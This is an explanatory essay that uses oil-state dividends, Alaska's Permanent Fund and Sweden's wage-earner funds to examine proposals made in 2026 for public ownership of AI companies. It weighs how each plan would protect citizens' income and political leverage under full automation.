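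Citizens of the Gulf oil states have little political power. The Saudi king appoints all 150 members of the Consultative Assembly, which can propose laws but not pass them. Qataris elected two thirds of a similar council for the first time in 2021, but a referendum ended the elections in 2024. For most of the period after 1963, Kuwait had an elected parliament that questioned ministers and sometimes drove them from office. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Many Kuwaitis were tired of the deadlock between parliament and government, so it is hard to say how many would have defended parliament if they could.

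This is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People can live well under it for decades, but their comfort may not be secure. During the Arab uprisings of early 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion of benefits, including half a million homes and 60,000 new jobs in the security forces. When oil prices fell a few years later, his successor's government cut public employees' allowances, though it restored them within seven months after widespread complaints. In 2020 it ended a monthly cost-of-living payment to state employees and tripled value-added tax from 5% to 15%, without giving citizens a vote in return. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well, since the benefits were largest when the government had most reason to fear an uprising.

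The Saudi government did restore the allowances in 2017, although no law or election forced it to. Rulers still care about being popular, and they may worry about the next uprising. A fund also protects them by letting them keep paying when revenue falls. Andersen and Ross point out that most oil-rich states save in good years for this purpose, which protects their political institutions as well as their budgets. The stable dividend that citizens want would also protect whoever pays it.

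Foreign workers complicate the argument that people get what their labour is worth to those in power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine out of ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the building, cleaning, nursing and engineering. The economy could not run without them, yet most are paid far less than citizens, who do much less of the necessary work. Being needed has not been enough to win these workers a larger share, and the authorities can deport those who strike.

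Two things seem to explain why citizens have fared better than migrant workers. Migrants have little leverage because recruiters can replace each of them from abroad. Citizens have something other than labour to offer, since they belong to the tribes and families whose loyalty the monarchies depend on, and many serve in the police and the army. A public that still had this kind of claim on its rulers after full automation might do as well as Qatari citizens have. Without that claim, people would be in the migrants' position and would also have no work.

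### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the only place that has paid its residents a dividend from publicly owned oil wealth for more than forty years. In 1976, voters approved a constitutional amendment that created the Alaska Permanent Fund and requires the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in it. The constitution allows the legislature to spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, wanted annual payments so that residents would have a reason to defend the fund against politicians.

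Alaska's first Permanent Fund dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. In 2022 each eligible resident received $3,284, which included a one-off payment of $662 towards energy costs. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000 again, worth less than a third of the original payment after inflation. The fund was larger than ever, but oil prices were low, and legislators wanted money for schools and other services without bringing back the income tax the state abolished in 1980. The state now draws about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and in 2025 less than a fifth of that went to residents as dividends.

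A formula in state law would have paid each person about $3,800 that year, but a court ruling lets legislators and the governor ignore it. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker faced a large deficit and vetoed about half of the money set aside for dividends, which cut the payment to $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them. It held that the constitution does not allow a law to reserve the fund's earnings for dividends in advance, so the legislature has to approve the payment each year, like any other spending, and the governor may veto it.

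Residents therefore own nothing that they could sell or defend in court, and the governor, not residents, chooses the fund's trustees. The courts do protect residents' right to equal treatment. In 1982 the United States Supreme Court struck down the state's original plan to pay people more the longer they had lived there, because it discriminated against newcomers. But politicians decide how much to pay out, so an equal share can still be very small.

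Voters have tried to protect the dividend. In an advisory vote in 1999, more than four fifths opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends and repayment of what Walker had withheld. The legislature refused to fund most of what he had promised, because the money would have had to come from schools, health care or the fund's principal. Attempts to write the dividend formula into the constitution have failed so far.

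Alaskans elected the legislators who cut the dividend, and many prefer good schools or low taxes to a larger cheque, so it would be unfair to call the cut disempowerment. But they have lost certainty about the income. This matters little to someone who also earns a salary, but it would matter enormously to someone with nothing else to live on. In case B of the first section, the citizens' whole income was a dividend of 1 unit. If that dividend had fallen as Alaska's did from 2022 to 2025, an ordinary budget dispute would have been enough to cut it to 0.3.

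Alaska also shows how much legal protection matters. The constitution protects the fund's principal, which the state has left intact through several budget crises. Only a statute protects the dividend, and it has fallen whenever money was short. A country that wanted people to live on a common fund would have to protect the payments at least as firmly as Alaska protects the principal, and accept cuts to other public services in bad years.

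### How far oil can stand in for AI

Oil states need fewer workers than other states, but those workers can be very powerful. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers stopped the country's exports. Soldiers could guard the wells but not run them, and the shah fled in January 1979. The strikers were a tiny part of the population, like the watchmen in Marx's factory. Under full automation, AI systems would run the wells, and nobody could stop exports by striking.

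Rulers with oil money still have to hire people to keep order. When protesters in Bahrain demanded political change in 2011, the monarchy relied heavily on foreigners. It already paid recruits from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan to fill many of its police jobs, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent in more than a thousand soldiers and police. A ruler with dependable AI systems could do without recruits or allies, and could watch far more people than any police force has been able to. Because oil has never replaced policemen, judges or officials, oil states are a milder case than the one the disempowerment argument describes.

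Oil states also depend on other countries in ways that would change if most of the world automated. They sell to foreign buyers, who can refuse to buy, as Iran and Venezuela have found under sanctions. They import weapons, medicines and engineering from countries that need educated and reasonably free workers to produce them. If those countries no longer needed such workers, they would lose that reason to look after their own people, and a government that mistreated its citizens would have less to fear from foreign customers and suppliers.

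Oil is a harsher test than AI would be in other ways too. Most governments that seized their oil in the 1970s were already undemocratic, so the new money went to rulers whom nobody could vote out. Many were also young states with weak courts. Advanced AI is coming largely from the United States, which has held elections for more than two centuries, and from China, where the Communist Party has not allowed a competitive national election since it took power in 1949. The oil record offers little reassurance about China, because the best-supported finding in the dispute is that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments last. It offers hardly any evidence about the United States. The nearest comparison is Norway, whose government still gets most of its money from people who work.

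## What would the public AI funds proposed in 2026 give people?

Norway's state claimed its seabed before any company had found much oil there. But AI companies already belong to investors, so a government that wanted a public stake would have to take shares, buy them or accept them as a gift. In 2026 American politicians and the companies proposed funds that would hold between 5% and 50% of the industry.

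The idea appealed to politicians on both the right and the left. In June President Donald Trump told reporters that a small stake in the AI giants would make people partners in the companies' success and make them rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Axios reported that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, had proposed a stake at least ten times what the industry had in mind in the same week.

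### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, and it had not become law by October. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Treasury would adjust the training threshold each year as training methods improved.

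The proposal also covers less famous companies. A firm that sold $250 million of networking equipment to data centres would have to give the public a half share, just as OpenAI would. Companies that also do other business, such as Google, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, and the public would get half of the AI part only. It is unclear whether a search engine that answers questions with AI would count as an AI operation.

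The companies would pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Each old shareholder would keep the same number of shares but own half as much of the company. The fund would also receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding a special class with extra votes.

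Whenever a company later sold shares to investors or gave them to staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund for free. This renewal rule would keep the fund's stake from falling below half. The stake could also grow. If a company with 200 shares, 100 of them held by the fund, bought back 20 from private owners, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 180, or 56%. A company could not avoid these requirements by moving its headquarters abroad if its shareholders or managers stayed much the same. A company that paid too little would owe 60% instead of 50%.

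### Who would vote the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the bill would give the American people control over the future of AI, but the bill gives citizens no votes in the companies. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would cast all votes attached to the fund's shares and choose people to sit on each company's board.

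The president would appoint seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists of candidates. The Senate majority leader would supply the names for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House the names for the other three. Five seats would go to people who represent labour or public safety, or who have experience of managing public funds, AI or privacy. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or take jobs with them for five years after leaving.

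The minority party would not write any of these lists, although Sanders's office calls them bipartisan. Its senior committee members would have to be consulted only about the five specialist seats. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to the same party, but the other three would not have to come from the opposition. All seven would start five-year terms at about the same time, so a single president could choose the whole commission.

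The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. That protection may be weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court has since 2020 been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue these goals even when this cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it. This differs from ordinary share ownership and gives the public owner more freedom than Norway's fund usually has in the companies it invests in. Keeping people in charge of important decisions is not among the five goals, though a commission that cared about it could probably count it as public safety.

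With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything. That support would be easy to get in a company with thousands of small investors. Citizens would find it much harder to influence the commission. They could read its votes, which it would have to publish every quarter, and if they disliked them, they could elect different leaders and wait for the commissioners' terms to end.

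### Could the fund slow all the companies together?

Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A common owner might be able to do this, as in the two-producer game.

The bill would largely take this advantage away. The commission could not use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinated how they compete, or had that effect. Suppose the commission wanted two rival developers to test their next models for three more months. If it voted for the delay at only one company, customers could move to the other. If it voted for the delay at both, it would be setting two rivals' release dates, which are one of the main things AI companies compete on.

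A supporter could answer that the commission would be applying the same safety standard to each company separately, as the goal of public safety requires. But the ban covers even votes that only have a coordinating effect, so a commission that ordered a joint slowdown would probably lose in court. It would face less legal risk if it required things that don't affect competition between the companies, such as letting outside inspectors read their records.

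American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that nobody could enforce the ban because the government's directors would sit on boards across the industry and share the same goals. Without enforcement, the fund could slow the companies down, but it could also help them keep prices high. Congress could settle the matter by allowing coordinated votes only on safety and requiring the commission to publish its reasons in advance, though the fund would still have no votes in Chinese companies.

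### What half the industry would pay

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year. At $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million Americans.

The money would be welcome, but it would not come close to replacing wages. Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so at the same payout rate the fund would have to be about 34 times as large to replace them. Its $7 trillion would equal about 4% of what American households owned in 2025, roughly $176 trillion, whereas in case B of the first section the public owned all the capital.

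The bill also wouldn't guarantee anyone $1,030. Congress would have to approve the spending each year, and it could use the money for direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. Alaska's legislators have had a similar choice and have often preferred to fund services. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, Scott Stanford complains that every proposal leaves the shares with the government and none explains how people would get any money. He is a little unfair to Sanders, whose office did name a sum, but he is right that citizens would have no enforceable claim.

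It is also unclear where the cash would come from, a question Fortune (2026) raises about AI wealth funds in general. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares, which leaves dividends as the obvious source. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to turn a profit while spending heavily on computers and energy. The commission could sell shares instead, but that would shrink the public's stake.

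The government would have paid nothing for its shares, and Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. But the payments depend on the fund's market value, so if the companies lost half their value, the $1,030 would fall to about $515. Families that had come to rely on the money would feel that loss.

### How quickly a fund can shrink

A fund that pays people an income can end up with a shrinking share of the economy's capital, even if its managers are honest and its investments do well. Suppose a public fund and private owners each start with 50 units of capital and earn 5% a year, but the fund pays out all its earnings while the private owners reinvest all of theirs.

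| Years passed | Fund's capital | Private owners' capital | Fund's share of all capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 50 | 81 | 38% |
| 20 | 50 | 133 | 27% |
| 50 | 50 | 573 | 8% |

The fund never loses money and pays citizens 2.5 units every year. But the economy grows more than sixfold in 50 years, so those 2.5 units matter less and less, like the fixed payments discussed earlier. A higher return hardly changes this. If both sides earned 15% and the fund still paid out 5% of its value, its share would be 29% after 20 years and 10% after 50.

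Real owners also spend some of their income. If the private owners spent 2% of their capital a year, the fund would still have 36% after 20 years and 19% after 50. A fund can keep its share only if it pays out no larger a fraction of its capital than other owners spend of theirs. The very rich spend a small fraction, so the more unequally the private half is owned, the less a public fund can pay out without losing share.

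The bill's renewal rule would prevent some of this. Whenever an AI company issued new shares to investors, the fund would receive as many for free, so its stake would not shrink. A new company would also have to give the fund half its shares once its AI business passed $200 million a year. The English landowners had no such claim on the factories that overtook them, so this is one of the bill's strongest features.

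The rule would not stop private shareholders from growing richer elsewhere. If the companies paid $700 billion a year in dividends, citizens would receive half and presumably spend most of it. Private shareholders would receive the other half, and those who didn't need to spend it could buy farmland, power stations, housing or foreign companies. If they reinvested all $350 billion each year, they would add $7 trillion of such assets in 20 years, even if nothing grew in value. They could also lend money to the AI companies, which would have to pay them interest before paying any dividends. If energy and land turned out to be scarce in an automated economy, the public would own little of what the AI companies depended on, despite owning half of the companies.

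### What the companies offered

OpenAI published its own proposals on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). They included a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to the text reproduced in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and the many other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. This wider portfolio would avoid much of the problem with Sanders's fund, because the public would also gain if the profits went to the companies that use AI.

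OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the fund's size, who would pay for it or who would run it. Tech Policy Press describes its mechanisms as vague. OpenAI would probably agree, since its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

In July, Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported a more definite plan, sketched by OpenAI's Sam Altman, for each big American AI company to put 5% of its shares into a government fund modelled on Alaska's. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree, or whether the government could do this without an act of Congress. The Fulcrum values a 5% stake in the leading companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, at about $800 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $118.

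Gardels also recalls Altman's earlier idea of a yearly tax on large companies of 2.5% of their value, paid in shares. This would eventually go further than Sanders's plan, though it sounds milder. A fund that received 2.5% of a company in new shares each year and never sold any would own 22% of it after 10 years and 40% after 20. Its share would pass half in the 28th year and keep growing. Altman's tax would also cover large companies that had nothing to do with AI, so private owners would have fewer ways to avoid it.

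On 18 October, Anthropic said it would also give up shares, putting 5% into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund rather than giving them to the government, if its stockholders agreed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) reports that the board could, but would not have to, add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. If each 50% rise were measured from the value at the previous step, the stake could reach 15% after a tenfold increase over the baseline. If each were measured as half of the original baseline, it could reach 41%.

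The first 5% of Anthropic's stock would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion at the valuations investors were discussing. Anthropic would wholly own the fund. Sarah Wolfolds, a researcher at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express in *From Carnegie to Claude* that this leaves decisions with the company and makes openness voluntary, whereas an American charitable foundation must pay out a minimum each year and publish its tax returns. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities and won't use any of the shares to pay for lobbying. The fund might give money directly to groups who lose work to AI, but Anthropic had not said how it would choose them. The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) that the company counts roughly 20% of its shares as pledged to the public good, including gifts its founders and staff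 have promised.

Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give its shares directly to the public, and promised one share in his company SpaceX to every child in America in 2027. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) estimates the gift at about $10.7 billion, or $146 a child. This is the only plan that would give people shares of their own, which no minister or board could later spend on something else. But one share is worth less than many families spend on groceries in a week, and it would give its owner no noticeable influence over the company.

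*Position* argues for a tax on AI use, which would not change who owns AI. People often call it a token tax, after tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that about 3% of AI companies' revenue might go to the government. If the industry took in $200 billion a year, that would raise $6 billion, or about $18 a person.

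A tax of 10 cents per million tokens adds 1% to the price when a million tokens cost $10, but doubles it when they cost 10 cents. Taxing a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem but would miss the AI that a company uses itself, such as the agents that do research inside Anthropic. Under full automation, this internal use could make up most AI use.

| Plan | Public stake | Who would receive the income | Who would decide | What citizens could do if ignored |
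|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each covered company | The public, if Congress approves | Seven commissioners and Congress | Elect new leaders |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Unspecified | Citizens, possibly directly | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Altman's 5% plan | 5% of each company that joins | Government and citizens | Probably the government | Elect new leaders |
| Anthropic's fund | None; the company keeps its 5% | Charities or groups it chooses | Anthropic | Protest or stop buying its products |
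| Musk's gift | None; one SpaceX share per child | Each child | Each child's family | Sell the share |
| Token tax | None | The treasury | Congress | Elect new leaders |

Nearly every plan that involves the state would leave voters relying on elections. None of the plans would let citizens withhold something that the companies or the government needed every month, as they could with labor in a strike or with the approval codes discussed earlier. The plans would therefore protect people fairly well as long as governments still had other reasons to respect elections.

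### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden tried something close to the Sanders bill. In the early 1970s its main trade union confederation, LO, bargained for similar pay across all companies, which left the most successful ones with large profits that their workers had agreed not to claim as wages. In 1975 LO's economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their yearly profits to union-controlled funds.

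Ownership would have changed slowly. If a company earned 10% a year on its capital and reinvested all the profit, its union fund would have gained about 1.8% of the company in new shares each year and reached a majority after 38 years. Meidner wanted the funds to spend their income on more shares and on things such as training, not on payments to individual workers, so they would not have shrunk like the fund in the table above.

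Business leaders fought the plan hard, and many voters disliked it. The Social Democrats lost power in 1976 and returned in 1982. They passed a much weaker law in December 1983, two months after around 75,000 people had marched against the funds in Stockholm. During the debate, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, whose job was to defend the funds, writing a rude verse about them.

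The law set up five regional funds that bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on profits and a small payroll charge. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and the payments were to stop in 1990. Local unions could claim half of the votes attached to a fund's shares in their own company, which gave workers a more direct say than the Sanders bill would give citizens. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished the funds. Much of the money went to research foundations.

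Sanders's fund would differ from Sweden's wage-earner funds in ways that might help it last. It would receive a half stake in the companies within months, so private owners would not have decades to resist a gradual loss of control. It might also pay people directly, as Alaska's fund does, which would give them a reason to defend it. Few Swedes would have noticed a difference in their bank accounts when their funds closed. But the American fund would rest on an ordinary law, as the Swedish funds did, so a later Congress could sell the shares. Sweden's unions could not secure their full plan even though they were among the strongest in the world and their members' work was indispensable. A fund may be harder to win once automation has made people's work less necessary.

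### Would Americans support it?

In a July 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling company Verasight, 69% favoured forcing AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Sampling error in a poll of that size is only about two or three points, but the wording of the question can matter much more. Stanciuc mentions wording as a reason for caution, alongside concerns about property rights and investment.

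People who support a public fund in principle may still disagree about what it should pay for. The companies affected also have far more money to spend on the debate than most of their opponents.

### Investment

The American Action Forum argues that the government would start picking winners and innovation would suffer. The renewal rule makes this objection stronger than its critics may have noticed.

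Suppose a company is worth $100 million after the fund has taken its half, and it needs another $50 million to build a data centre. New investors will want shares worth $50 million, and the company has to give the fund an equal number for free. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is worth $150 million. The fund owns $75 million of that, the new investors own $50 million, and the original private owners are left with $25 million, half of what they had before. They would break even only if the $50 million investment added $100 million to the company's value.

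A company with large profits could reinvest them without this penalty, because the fund would also give up its half of the dividends. The rule would therefore hurt established companies much less than young ones that depend on investors. Young companies could borrow instead, but that would make them more likely to fail, and the bill forbids the fund from rescuing them.

Congress could remove most of the problem by making the fund buy its half of any new shares at the market price. In the example, the fund and the investors would each pay $25 million, and the original owners would keep their $50 million. The fund would have to pay for the shares out of its dividends, so citizens would receive less. Norway similarly shares costs by letting oil companies deduct their investments before it taxes their profits.

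A shortage of money would hold back careful and careless AI companies alike, and only in the United States, though people who worry about gradual disempowerment might welcome slower investment in AI.

### Political control

American Action Forum also expects companies to use their government directors to win contracts and keep out competitors. It expects suppliers to care more about their relationship with the White House than about their products. Zuckerman suspects AI companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that owned a tenth of an industry, let alone half, would find it hard to let that industry fail.

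Wilkins and Tucker (2026), two American supporters of public ownership, reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the Trump administration has already announced deals to take shares in more than two dozen companies, with less public debate than Sanders's bill would require. It obtained 10% of the chipmaker Intel while retiring a government grant. Wilkins and Tucker argue that the important question is whether the public gets any real say, and that other rich countries have long owned parts of large companies such as Renault and Volkswagen.

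The bill's published votes and conflict-of-interest rules would be a clear improvement on private deals between ministers and chief executives, but they would not prevent a president from appointing seven loyal commissioners. Every powerful regulator carries that risk, though a regulator can usually only stop a company from doing something. This commission could also influence what a company's AI systems tell millions of people, through the directors it put on the company's board.

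### A government that profits from what it regulates

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in whether the company could release a model. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) does not reject a wealth fund outright, but it argues that public ownership would tie the public interest to AI companies' profits and share prices, and that there are better ways to reach Sanders's goals.

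If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payment would fall by about $103 a person. Under Altman's 5% plan, the loss would be about $12 a person. Altman's plan would therefore give the government a much weaker motive to protect the companies, but also much less power over them.

Governments already face a version of this conflict, because they tax the profits of companies they regulate. Under Sanders's proposal, the commissioners would also have a legal duty to promote public safety, even at the expense of profit. While most people still earned wages, many voters would probably accept $103 less a year in return for safer AI. If the payment were their only income, supporting the safety rule would mean giving up a tenth of it.
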